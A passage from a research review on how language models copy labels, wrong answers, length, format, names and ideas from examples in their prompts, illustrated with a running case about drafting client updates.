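*Circular Reasoning* (2026) links the start of many such loops to points where the model's reasoning is stuck and it writes phrases of reflection, which then attract a large share of its attention. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which studies models with some weights removed, found that probabilities quickly reach their maximum once a sentence begins to repeat.

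In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into the recent output of two speech models that had not used it before. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds. Something similar could happen when a model writes several updates in one conversation. If it copies a phrase from the sample into the first update, the phrase appears twice in its context when it writes the second.

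### When a higher probability changes the text

In the test on capital cities, the context moved the wrong capital from an average rank of 1,757 to 38, but the correct answer's average rank was 1.00 with or without it. Software that always picks the most probable token would therefore have given the same answers in both cases. Software that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would sometimes choose the wrong capital, but many programs first discard the least likely tokens.

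A small rise in probability could matter more over a whole document, because the model has many chances to copy. Suppose a phrase from the sample had a 0.1% chance of starting at each of the 240 tokens in an update. If the chances were independent, the phrase would appear in 21% of updates. In practice, the chance would vary widely between positions, so a measurement at one position is not enough to predict how often the phrase will appear.

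The entrainment studies do not test this. They score one word or one sentence, and the free-form answers they collect are replies to short questions. The longest contexts, used in *The Intrusion Pathway*, are unrelated paragraphs of about 100 tokens, less than half the length of the Harlow update. None of the studies tests a leading commercial model, and the largest model they use has 72 billion parameters. Liu and Chu also switched off Qwen3's reasoning, so their results do not show whether a model that works through a request before answering would copy less.

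## Experiments on copied answers, length and format

A higher probability for sample text matters to a user only when it changes the answer. Researchers measure this effect by changing the examples in a prompt, keeping the task the same and scoring what the model writes. Most use tasks with short answers, because software can check a label or a number.

### Copying the label of a similar example

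Min and colleagues gave each model 16 labelled examples in their experiments with random labels. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When the labels were always wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of examples in multiple choice, but its classification score fell by nearly 10 points.

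The study tested six language models with two scoring methods each and counted them as 12 models. Direct scoring picks the label that is most probable after the input. Channel scoring puts the label first and picks the label that makes the input most probable. With direct scoring, models did 5 to 16 points worse when the sample labels were random English words than when they were chosen at random from the real labels.

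Randomly chosen examples seldom resemble the item the model has to label. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, gave GPT-J the examples closest to each test item instead, and random labels then did much more harm. In one illustration, a review says that a player is "not worth the price", and an example says nearly the same. The model gave the review whichever label that example had, "great" or "terrible".

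The researchers then put the test item itself among the examples, with either the right label or the wrong one.

| Answers that matched the identical example's label (%) | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| The example had the right label | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| The example had the wrong label | 73.9 | 81.7 |

Without examples, GPT-J labelled 73.2% of the customer reviews correctly. Because there were only two possible labels, it would have matched a wrong label about 27% of the time without copying. Lyu and colleagues call the model's tendency to copy labels from its examples the copying effect.

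The figures come from channel scoring, which may enlarge the effect. The example in the prompt is a label followed by the review, and the method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the same review after each label. An induction head that matches the label would raise the probability of the review's opening words only after the label that preceded them in the example.

Near matches can also lower accuracy. When Lyu and colleagues collected sentences similar to each test item and labelled them at random, GPT-J's accuracy on the reviews fell to 62.1%, below its accuracy with no examples. They then replaced each match with the sentence next to it in its source text, and replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great". Accuracy rose to 80.1%, which suggests that the copying depended on a close match and on the exact label word.

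By analogy, the Harlow sample may be riskier for the dental practice's next update than for Calder's, because the sentences around last week's hours and total would closely match those in the practice's new update.

### Where false examples take effect

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave every item of a class the same wrong label within a prompt, so every vegetable might be labeled "sport". They tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets.

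With 40 incorrectly labelled examples, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate than with 40 correct ones. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points, and an even mixture of right and wrong labels lowered it by 12. These drops are larger than the averages that Min and colleagues found, probably because GPT-J was already an exception in that study and because the damage grew with the number of examples. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the wrong label shown in the examples about twice as often as it had with no examples, so it was copying those labels and not just guessing.

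Halawi and colleagues used the "logit lens" to find where in the model the wrong answers arose. This method turns the vector after each layer into a prediction, as if the model ended there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples. From what the researchers call the "critical layers" onward, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with false ones.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the separation came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, at layers 13 to 17 in Llama-2-7B and at layers 10 to 13 in an instruction-tuned version of GPT-NeoX. The researchers then switched off the later layers.

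| Accuracy (%) | False labels, all layers | False labels, late layers off | Correct labels, all layers | Correct labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

GPT-J gained about 10 points with false labels and lost little with correct ones. The gains in the other two models were small compared with the measurement uncertainty. In GPT-J, switching off only the attention heads in the late layers worked equally well, while switching off only the feed-forward networks had almost no effect.

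Using only a toy task, Halawi and colleagues found five heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, that attended to the labels of earlier items from the same class and promoted those labels. Removing these "false induction heads" closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones across the 14 datasets, so most of the effect came from other parts of the model or persisted through other heads.

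Following consistent wrong labels is not always a fault, since a user might mean to rename the classes. But the models seem to have done more than learn new names. On one set of film reviews, the early layers did better than chance when the false labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not when they were "A" and "B".

Models can also pick up a systematic error in arithmetic. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines models given example sums whose answers are all one too high. The models split the task into ordinary addition and an extra step, which they learned from the examples. The Harlow mistake could reappear with new figures in the same way, although a single wrong total is much weaker evidence of a rule than a series of them.

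Small models do not always learn a reversed rule. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave models film reviews with the labels swapped, and the models' answers matched the swapped labels 51.6% of the time on one dataset and 52.6% on another. Guessing would give 50%, so the examples disturbed the models' usual answers without teaching them the new rule. The paper also stresses that no answer matched both the true label and its opposite, but this is impossible when there are only two labels.

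*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that several small models did learn swapped labels on tasks such as spotting hate speech, and that they did better with more examples. Some of these models have about 1.2 billion parameters and use little or no attention. Size alone therefore does not explain the failure in the other study.

### Wrong answers in front of newer models

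Recent experiments on commercial models mostly show the model a wrong answer to the question it is being asked, which is more like a faulty draft than a sample output from a different task. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 43 questions about shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply.

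The planted answer was usually the model's most common mistake on that question, which would make it easier to accept. In a test on graduate-level science questions with four options, the researchers instead planted a wrong option chosen at random. They tested seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and measured what share of each model's wrong answers matched the planted one. About a third would match if the prompt had no influence.

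| Planted wrong answer | Share of wrong answers that repeated it, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Suggested once by the user | 35% to 89% |
| In two earlier replies | 45% to 87% |
| In ten earlier replies | 75% to 99% |

A single suggestion barely affected which wrong option one model chose, but it had a very large effect on others. Repeating the suggestion brought all seven models close to copying it.

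Nam and colleagues also supplied correct but unusual solutions to five programming problems. On average, 28% of the commercial models' programs matched the sample when the user suggested it, and 20% when it appeared as an earlier reply. For a problem about rearranging the letters "abc", the sample listed all six arrangements with their answers. Claude first solved the problem by counting letters out of place, but after seeing the sample it reproduced the list exactly. GPT-4.1 made only small stylistic changes.

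Smaller models give similar results. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes tests in which models received a chain of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. A model with 3 billion parameters gave that answer 63% of the time in arithmetic and 76% on common-sense questions. A model with 7 billion parameters gave it 66% of the time on the common-sense questions.

Seeing that an attempt failed can make a model more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models working as agents saw a tool call and a message that it had failed. The failed call then became about 500,000 times more probable relative to the correct one, or two to three times per token. A warning that a sample contains an error may therefore not stop a small model from copying the error.

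### Length as a clue and length as a target

A model can use the length of a text to choose its label and, separately, can write at the length of its examples. Schoch and Ji (2025) tested the first effect in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*. They chose examples so that one class had the longest texts and the other the shortest, then checked accuracy on new texts of every length.

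Accuracy dropped when a new text's length did not fit the pattern for its class. In Llama 3 8B, this length bias began to appear at around eight examples, more than the two or three in the length-band calculation, and usually grew as the researchers added more. An average difference of about three tokens between the classes could be enough to cause it. In one model family, with sizes up to 6.7 billion parameters, larger models were not consistently more or less affected. All these models chose labels, so the results do not show how long a model's own writing would be.

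In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on output length. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on texts suitable for primary schools and gave it maths problems. Some prompts included three worked examples of the relevant skill. The example problems stayed the same, but their solutions were written in three styles.

| Solutions in the examples | Accuracy, primary-school problems | Accuracy, harder problems | Average answer, characters |
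|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.0% | 6.0% | 352 |
| Full sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% | 374 |
| Equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% | 99 |
| Final answer only | 9.2% | 0.2% | 41 |

Examples written in full sentences resembled the model's usual style and changed little. Examples containing only equations made its answers 72% shorter and halved its accuracy on primary-school problems. The model probably needed the working it had stopped writing out, in which case copying the examples' form directly damaged the content. When Li and colleagues replaced the examples with written explanations of the method, neither the style nor the accuracy of the answers changed.

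The paper gives the same average lengths, 374, 99 and 41 characters, for both the examples and the model's answers, so these numbers cannot show how closely the answers matched the examples in length. One set is probably a duplicate of the other. A printed example of the shortest style, "Answer: 100", has 11 characters, which suggests that the figures describe the model's answers.

*Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (2025) gives a finer comparison, using example summaries of four lengths.

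| Words in each example summary | GPT-4 Turbo's summaries | Llama-2-13B's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| 15 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 16.3 | 14.8 |

Between the shortest and longest examples, each extra word in an example lengthened GPT-4 Turbo's summaries by about 0.63 words and Llama's by about 0.56. Summary length followed example length but varied less. If the prompts also stated a target length, part of the effect would be due to that instruction.

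Other evidence is less well controlled. In *GRAD*, Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write short examples for maths questions. They show a case where these examples led to a shorter answer than examples from a database did. The two sets also differed in content and layout, and the prompts limited the answer to 256 tokens.

### Layout and fixed phrases

Gabouj and colleagues show a case in which the examples had the heading "Reasoning" and a bulleted list of steps, and the answer had the same heading and a bulleted list. When the examples were in paragraphs, so was the answer. The LittleLearner experiment is a more controlled test because it changed the style of the worked solutions while keeping the problems the same.

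Models may copy the pattern of a prompt further than the user intended, because a list of sample questions and answers has no obvious end. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) found that one to three examples brought answers closer to the required format, but some models then continued the series by writing new questions.

Yan and colleagues found that examples made the stock phrase "Let's think step by step" more probable, largely because of other text the examples shared. When the researchers hid a repeated "//" marker, most of the increase disappeared. They also found that as they moved the answers to option D in more of the examples, the model chose D more often. The position of an answer should carry no information about the next question, yet this layout pattern affected the model's answers.

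Adding examples does not always make a model match their format more closely. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), models sorted news articles into four categories. They were told to reply with the category name only, and every example ended in a bare category name. Llama 3.3 70B still had trouble keeping to the format, which the paper attributes to the growing length of the prompt.

### When an instruction and a sample disagree

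Tom could leave the 180-word sample in the prompt and tell the model to write 90 words without bullets. Whether this works may depend on what he asks for. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) reports that a model almost perfectly followed requests for a specific number of sentences or bullet points. Stated lengths seem harder to follow. On *LIFEBench* (2025), models kept to them slightly better when the text to summarise was longer, but even the best model scored below 50 out of 100 for length on texts of more than 5,000 words.

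Neither result involves a sample of the wrong length, and there seems to be no controlled test in which the prompt asks for one length and the samples show another. The earlier calculation, in which a precise request for 90 words outweighed three samples of 180 words, is still only a prediction about an ideal reader of the prompt.

*IHEval* (2025) gave models formatting rules at the start of a conversation and then added turns that conflicted with them. The average score for following the rules fell from 79.6 to 68.9, and then to 59.5 as more of the conversation conflicted. An earlier answer in the wrong format acts much like a sample, but some of the conflict came from the user's earlier instructions, so the drop does not measure copying alone.

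Goworek and Dubossarsky describe a 2026 study by Camassa and Shiller in which repeated examples that contradicted an instruction could lead models to follow the examples instead. Scores on standard ability tests poorly predicted which models would do this.

In Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment with redefined words, one sentence that contradicted the instruction could reverse the model's preference, but a sentence that used a word as instructed added almost nothing to the instruction's effect. If the same is true of documents, a sample that breaks an instruction could do more harm than a sample that follows it does good.

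### What models copy most reliably

The evidence is strongest that models copy an answer when the new question is the same as the example's or nearly identical, and that they copy a form all the examples share, such as a set of labels or a style of working. Output length moves toward that of the examples but can still fall well short of matching it. Models adopt a consistent false rule less reliably, and usually after many examples. This ranking is rough because the studies used different models and measures.

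Copying could be either more or less common in a project update than in these tasks. The tests usually give a model several question-and-answer pairs, so it can compare them and see how the answer changes with the question. Tom's prompt has one document and no record of the request behind it. But his prompt also contains facts about Calder that conflict with the sample, while in a classification task the model may have only its training to contradict a false label.

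Short answers also leave little room for partial copying. A label either matches the example's or doesn't, but a client update can have the right name and suitable new sentences and still follow the example by including a paragraph about hours that nobody asked for. A test that scores only one label or one total would miss this kind of copying.

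## Names, phrases and structure carried into longer documents

A letter or report contains hundreds of choices, so a model can copy some of them from a sample and get the rest right. Few researchers have counted this partial copying. The evidence comes mostly from translation errors, companies' guides to their own models, and accounts of people and agents at work.

### Templates, stock phrases and false statements

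Copied material does most harm when it makes a claim about the new case.

| Copied from the Harlow update | What it claims about Calder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Kind regards, Tom Ashby" | Nothing | Harmless |
| A list of hours by type of work | That the client wants to see the hours | Unhelpful, but true if the hours are right |
| "within the budget we agreed in March" | That there is a budget, that it dates from March and that the work is within it | Probably false |
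| "Harlow Dental" | Who the client is | False, and it reveals another client's name |

The budget phrase may be the most dangerous of the four because it sounds like something the agency writes to everyone and contains no name that would show it was copied.

Copying a harmless structure can also lead to a false statement. If the sample has a "Testing" bullet and Tom's notes on Calder mention no testing, the model has to drop the bullet, leave it empty or make something up.

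It can be hard to tell where a copied detail came from, because a prompt usually contains more than the sample. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study that gave models plot summaries of book passages and treated matching runs of five words as signs that the models had memorised the books. The summaries already contained the characters' names, the events in order and some of the books' exact phrases, so a model could have built many of the matches from the prompt. The paper does not use this to explain the long matches. Similarly, if both the Harlow sample and Tom's notes on Calder mention a Thursday deadline, Tom can't tell whether the model copied "Thursday" in the new update from the sample.

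### Translations that repeat an example

In translation, the source text determines what the output should mean, so a sentence about something else stands out. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, gave models five example translations followed by a new sentence to translate. The examples were similar in meaning to the new sentence. All four models had 7 billion parameters:

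- Llama-2 is a general-purpose model.
- Tower is Llama-2 with further training on text in several languages, a third of it originals paired with their translations.
- Tower-Mono had the same amount of further training without the pairs.
- TowerInstruct is Tower with extra training on instructions for translation tasks.

A larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then graded each translation for hallucination, meaning content the source does not support. The table counts only the worst grade, "full hallucination", where the output has nothing to do with the source.

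| Full hallucinations | English to German (1,174 sentences) | German to English (1,021) | English to Russian (1,107) | Russian to English (1,017) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 3 | 2 | 23 | 1 | 29 (0.67%) |
| Tower-Mono | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 15 (0.35%) |
| Tower | 1 | 11 | 10 | 2 | 24 (0.56%) |
| TowerInstruct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 (0.07%) |

Tower's full hallucinations were usually copies of one of the examples, while Llama-2's were not. Even if all 24 of Tower's were copies, that would be about one sentence in 180. But this count includes only full hallucinations, and a translation that was correct except for a name copied from an example would have received a milder grade.

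Zaranis and colleagues did not run the models without examples, so the study doesn't show how many of these sentences Tower would otherwise have translated correctly. This matters less for the copying itself, since Tower is very unlikely to have produced the translation of a different sentence by chance.

The researchers also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output by adding up the flow of information through the model's layers. In one copied translation, the source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as the first example. They then tested how well a low source contribution identified full hallucinations across translations. If you pick one of Tower's full hallucinations from German to English and one of its other translations at random, the hallucination has the lower source contribution 97.3% of the time. From English to Russian, the figure is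 88.7% for Tower but only 52.3% for Llama-2, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This fits the finding that Tower's failures were mostly copies and Llama-2's were not.

Some copying seems to depend on what happens after the first few words. In one case, Llama-2 and Tower both drew mainly on the first example at the start. Llama-2 then shifted to the source sentence and translated it correctly, while Tower drew more and more on the example and copied it. Induction heads may explain why Tower kept copying once it had started, but the study did not test this.

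How much a model uses its examples on average is a poor guide to whether it will copy one outright. Tower drew less on the examples than Llama-2, probably because it had already learned to translate, yet more of its failures were copies. An example's position is also a poor guide. For Llama-2 and Tower-Mono, the first of the five examples contributed more than any other in over 95% of translations, compared with 20% if position made no difference, but one of the copies that Zaranis and colleagues show came from the last example.

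### What "copying" means in translation research

Reports of "copying" in machine translation are often unrelated to the examples in the prompt. Zhang, Haddow and Birch (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation*, tested GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter model, on English, German and Chinese. They list copying among its faults, using the word for phrases from the source that the model left untranslated. In one case, it wrote an English sentence with the name of a Chinese park authority still in Chinese characters. In another, with no examples in the prompt, it repeated the words "Translate from English to Chinese" instead of translating them. Counting such errors as copying from examples would overstate how often models copy their examples.

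The same study shows that an example can help a great deal without supplying any content. On encyclopedia text, one randomly chosen example raised the average score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, from 33.9 to 48.3. Encyclopedia examples also improved translations of computing text by about 19.5 points in both directions between English and German. Some of the improvement was in form, since without examples GLM-130B often translated into traditional Chinese characters mixed with garbled codes, while the reference translations used simplified characters.

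A single example was still a gamble. In smaller tests with 100 different random choices of example, one example often did worse than none.

Zhang and colleagues also paired source sentences with unrelated translations. This almost always made the output worse, and more false pairs did more damage. Min and colleagues had found that random labels did little harm in classification, but a label is one of a few options the model may already know. In translation, the content of the examples evidently matters too, so the earlier result may not apply to longer outputs.

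### Summaries and descriptions of data

Researchers usually score summaries with ROUGE, which measures the words a summary shares with a reference written by a person. Suppose the reference is "Calder will choose a map supplier by Friday". One model writes "Calder will pick a map supplier by Friday", and another writes "Harlow will choose a map supplier by Friday". Each shares seven of its eight words with the reference, so both score 0.875 on the single-word version of ROUGE, even though the first uses an acceptable synonym and the second names the wrong company.

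*Demonstration Notebook* (2024) tested Llama3-8B on summarizing chat messages. The model's ROUGE score was 32.8 with no examples, 33.4 with random ones and 35.8 with examples chosen by the paper's method. Only checking the names in the summaries could show whether the model copied any from the random examples. It may have copied none, but the gain would also be 0.6 if a better format raised the scores of 95 in every 100 summaries by one point while the other five lost seven points each for including someone from an example: (95 × 1 − 5 × 7) / 100 = 0.6.

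In *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning* (2026), ChatGPT wrote the short lists of main points that some journals print with an article. Scores generally rose with more examples, but on one of the three datasets the best result came with a single example. The paper suggests that the example papers differed so much from the test papers that adding more drew the model towards the wrong content. This would be content anchoring, but the evidence is a lower ROUGE score, which a change of length or layout could also produce.

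An older experiment has the same gap. *What Makes Data-to-Text Generation Hard for Pretrained Language Models?* (2022) tested GPT2-XL on turning structured data into sentences. With no examples, the model often copied the data. With three examples, it wrote much more fluently but often added facts that weren't in the data. Some of those facts may have come from the examples, but the paper doesn't compare the added facts with the examples. GPT2-XL is also far weaker than any current model, and it invented facts for many reasons.

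### Medical records

When a model extracts information from a patient's notes, it could copy a symptom from an example into the patient's record. Checking each finding against the notes can catch many such errors. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a plan for a study of a connective tissue disorder, puts examples in the prompt and requires the model to mark each finding in the text of the patient's note. Software then discards any finding whose exact words do not appear in that note.

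If an example mentions a dislocated shoulder and the new patient's note does not, the check will remove "dislocated shoulder" from the results. The check won't catch the error if the note says "no history of dislocated shoulder" and the model, following the example, records the injury as present, because the words do appear in the note. The plan handles judgements about whether a finding is present separately, by limiting the model to a fixed set of answers and analysing the remaining errors. It does not yet report how often the model copies findings from examples, because it contains no results.

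This kind of check works well for extraction, where every correct answer appears in the input. A client update has to contain new sentences, so Tom could check its names and figures against his notes, but not every phrase.

### Stock phrases in conversation

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* warns that a model given sample phrases may use them word for word and start to sound repetitive. The guide lists this as a common failure that is not unique to GPT-4.1, but gives no figures for how often it happens.

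The guide also prints a prompt for a fictional phone company and one reply from GPT-4.1. This example shows how hard it can be to distinguish copying from following instructions. The prompt contains a list of sample phrases and a complete sample conversation about family plans. The user then asks about the cost of international service in France.

| In GPT-4.1's reply | In the prompt | Likely reason |
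|---|---|---|
| The company's greeting, word for word | A rule to always use this greeting | Instruction |
| "You'd like to know", then the customer's question | The same opening words in the sample conversation, and a rule to repeat the request back | Sample for the words, instruction for the step |
| "Let me check the latest details for you—one moment, please." | Two sample phrases, one with "Let me check that for you" and one with "the latest details" | Sample phrases, which the prompt said to use |
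| Emojis between sentences | A rule to use them, and emojis in the sample | Either |

The third sentence appears to combine parts of two sample phrases, so a search for either complete phrase would miss it. No details about family plans carried over into the reply. The reply follows the same order as the sample conversation, but the rules already specified most of that order. This is a single output that a company chose to print, and there is no run without the sample to compare it with. It therefore illustrates the problem of attribution but provides little evidence of how often copying happens.

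Repetition may be more noticeable in speech. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* says the company's voice model follows sample phrases closely, and links robotic repetition to their use. xAI's *Speech to Speech API* also describes a model that follows them closely. The two companies' tips match almost point by point, including the advice to add a rule asking for variety, so they should probably not count as independent observations.

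Gupta and Ishihara's comparison of product reviews is still the best measurement of copied phrases in recent text models. An exact match shows that the model reused a sentence of praise, but not whether the praise is true of the new product.

Some traces that a prompt leaves in a model's output are invisible to readers. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that software could infer facts in the prompts of leading commercial models from the models' answers to unrelated, harmless requests.

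### People writing prompts

People who write prompts usually judge a sample by the few outputs they see. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people without expertise in AI try to design chatbot prompts and often fail. They did not measure how often a model copies the prompts.

Example dialogue is particularly difficult for chatbot designers. Suppose a designer wants a patient, friendly chatbot for a dental practice and writes a sample conversation about a lost filling. If the first test question is also about a lost filling, the chatbot may give an excellent answer by repeating the sample. The designer cannot tell from that conversation whether the chatbot has learned the sample's tone or only its wording. A question about an unpaid bill would be a better test, because the right answer can share the sample's tone but almost none of its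 content.

### An agent that follows its own earlier work

An agent can create its own samples. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes this problem at Manus, which sells an AI agent. Each time the agent acts, such as by opening a file, the software adds the action and its result to the text the model reads next. A typical task takes about 50 actions, so the model soon has a long record of its own work.

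In Ji's example, an agent reviewing a batch of 20 résumés often repeated similar actions because the record was full of them. By the last résumé, it had 19 earlier reviews to imitate. Ji reports that this led to drift, overgeneralisation and sometimes hallucination. To counter this, the company slightly varied the wording, layout and order of the record.

The account is first-hand, but it comes from a business describing its own product and includes no controlled comparison. Ji does not say how many reviews went wrong or how the agent did when it read each résumé without the others in its context. Ji also notes that models tend to do worse as their context gets longer, which could explain some of the errors without any copying.

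The user may also want the agent to take the same steps for every candidate, since that treats them alike. It becomes a fault when the agent skips a question that one unusual résumé raises, or carries a judgement about one candidate over to the next. Ji's description is too general to show which of these happened, or how often.

Ji's advice on failed actions conflicts with some of the experimental evidence. Ji recommends leaving them in the record, saying that a model that sees an action fail becomes less likely to try it again. In *Feedback That Backfires*, small models became more likely to repeat a failed call after seeing it. Manus used larger models, which may be better at using the error message, but Ji gives no figures that would resolve the conflict.

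### Why the evidence from code is stronger

Few studies measure how often current models leak names and facts from sample outputs. Zaranis and colleagues provide the clearest count, but it covers only single sentences and models with 7 billion parameters. Gupta and Ishihara tested recent commercial models but counted matching sentences whether or not they were true. The evidence that models copy a sample's entire section structure is even weaker, because instructions and ordinary conventions often call for the same structure.

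Experiments on code have two advantages over experiments on documents. Researchers can change the existing code while keeping the task the same, as Sun and colleagues did with secure and insecure files, and they can run the new program to test it for a particular flaw, however the model wrote it. To check a document such as a client update, someone has to compare each claim, such as whether a launch is on track, with the facts. This is slow, so studies of documents tend to count overlapping words instead.

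Leaked names are an exception, because software can search the outputs for a name that appears only in the sample. Finding rare leaks would still take many runs. Full hallucinations made up 0.56% of Tower's translations. If false names appeared in documents at that rate, 20 trial documents would have only an 11% chance of including one, and it would take about 540 to have a 95% chance. A user who has read 20 clean updates therefore has little reason to conclude that the next one will name the right client.

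## Loss of variety when samples guide many outputs

When a user wants many different results, such as product ideas, exercises or data for training another model, a sample can make the results too similar, even if each one is acceptable. Suppose Tom asks for ten article ideas for the dental practice's website and shows the model one idea about nervous children. If six of the ten are also about children, each might make a decent article, but he has fewer subjects to choose from.

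### Comparing sets of outputs

Chat models give similar answers even without a sample, so testing the sample's effect again means removing or swapping it, this time comparing whole sets of outputs. The table shows made-up results for Tom's request. Ten ideas form 45 pairs, and the last column counts the pairs that share a subject.

| Source of the ten ideas | Number of ideas on each subject | Pairs that share a subject |
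|---|---|---|
| Ten people, one idea each | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Model, no sample | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 |
| Model, sample about children | 6 (children), 2, 1, 1 | 16 |
| Model, sample about whitening | 6 (whitening), 2, 1, 1 | 16 |
| Five ideas from each of the two sets above | 3 (children), 3 (whitening), 2, 1, 1 | 7 |

With the sample about children, the model produces 14 more matching pairs than the people do. Eight of the 14 appear without any sample, so the sample accounts for the other six, or 43%. Swapping the sample changes the repeated subject from children to whitening. With several different samples (last row), the model produces fewer matching pairs than it does with no sample, so using several different samples can increase variety.

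### How similar outputs are without a sample

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, for Python exercises on 20 combinations of a theme, such as cooking, and a programming concept, such as loops. The prompt contained no sample exercise. For each combination, 50 exercises contained the equivalent of about eight distinct, usable ones, based on the Vendi score, which is 1 if all 50 exercises are identical and 50 if they are entirely dissimilar.

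Telling the model to think step by step made no measurable difference. Telling it to brainstorm about the theme before considering the programming concept raised the count to about 12. When three experts sorted exercises into groups by hand, they found about nine groups with the step-by-step prompt and 16 with the brainstorming prompt. So if a teacher supplies a sample exercise and gets only eight distinct exercises out of 50, the sample may not be the cause.

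The chat format explains part of this similarity. Chat software wraps each request in a template that marks where the user's and the model's turns begin. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five open models with up to 8 billion parameters the same instructions with and without the template. The nine tasks included answering questions, continuing stories and inventing news.

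Outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For most tasks, the researchers measured variety with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On one set of short stories, removing the template doubled the average distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's continuations, from 0.19 to 0.38.

Replacing the markers with meaningless ones helped only a little. Even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced variety compared with a bare instruction. Yun and colleagues suggest that during instruction tuning, models learn to associate a chat layout with a narrow range of answers. Their scores measure variety, not quality, so some of the extra variety may come from worse answers.

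Ordinary chats always include the chat template, so the template cannot explain why a chat with a sample differs from one without. But it would distort the results of a study that tested the sample in a chat and the baseline without one as plain text.

Asking for originality doesn't remove the similarity either. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave five models 81 design briefs on subjects ranging from irrigation systems to political campaign messages. They combined the briefs with 25 prompts that contained instructions but no sample outputs. Two were plain controls, and most of the others followed established creativity methods such as brainstorming.

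The creativity prompts produced more novel ideas than the control prompts. Novelty was measured as distance in meaning from the control prompts' ideas. Short instructions to go beyond obvious answers were among the most effective. However, the five models' ideas remained close to one another in meaning and leaned heavily towards digital technology. Adding a surprising adjective to a brief also made ideas more novel but less varied, so a set of ideas can move away from the usual answers while becoming more alike.

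In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) call such narrowing "design fixation", a term from research on human designers. People who fixate usually produce designs that resemble an example they have seen. The researchers attribute fixation in AI models mainly to imbalances in the training data, but also list the model's architecture and the user's prompt as causes.

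In one study, ten novice designers created 96 office chair designs with GPT-4o and the image generator Midjourney. The researchers collected 105 chairs from the Red Dot design contest to judge the designs' originality. The study did not compare designers who had a sample chair with designers who had none, so it provides little evidence about what a sample adds.

### Adding examples of good ideas

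*Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (Girotra et al., 2023) compared product ideas from students and GPT-4. Potential customers' average probability of buying was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.8% for GPT-4's ideas without sample ideas in its prompt, and 49.3% when the prompt included good ideas. The study did not establish how similar the ideas in each group were.

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity. The task was to invent a physical product for college students that would cost $50 or less. GPT-4 generated one group of ideas from a prompt without samples, and the other from a prompt with six ideas that had scored well in earlier classes.

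| | Students | GPT-4, no samples | GPT-4, six good ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average probability of buying | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the 40 best | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty rating | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity between ideas | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

Without samples, GPT-4's ideas were 0.193 more similar to each other than the students' ideas were, and with samples they were 0.207 more similar. The samples therefore account for 0.014 of the gap, or about 7%. The 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from 0.001 to 0.027, so the effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

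Part of the gap reflects GPT-4's uniform style. When the researchers had a model rephrase all 400 ideas, about 80% of the original gap remained for the ideas written without samples and about 90% for those written with them. On these rounded figures, the samples' share of the gap rises to about 17%, but most of the gap is still there without them.

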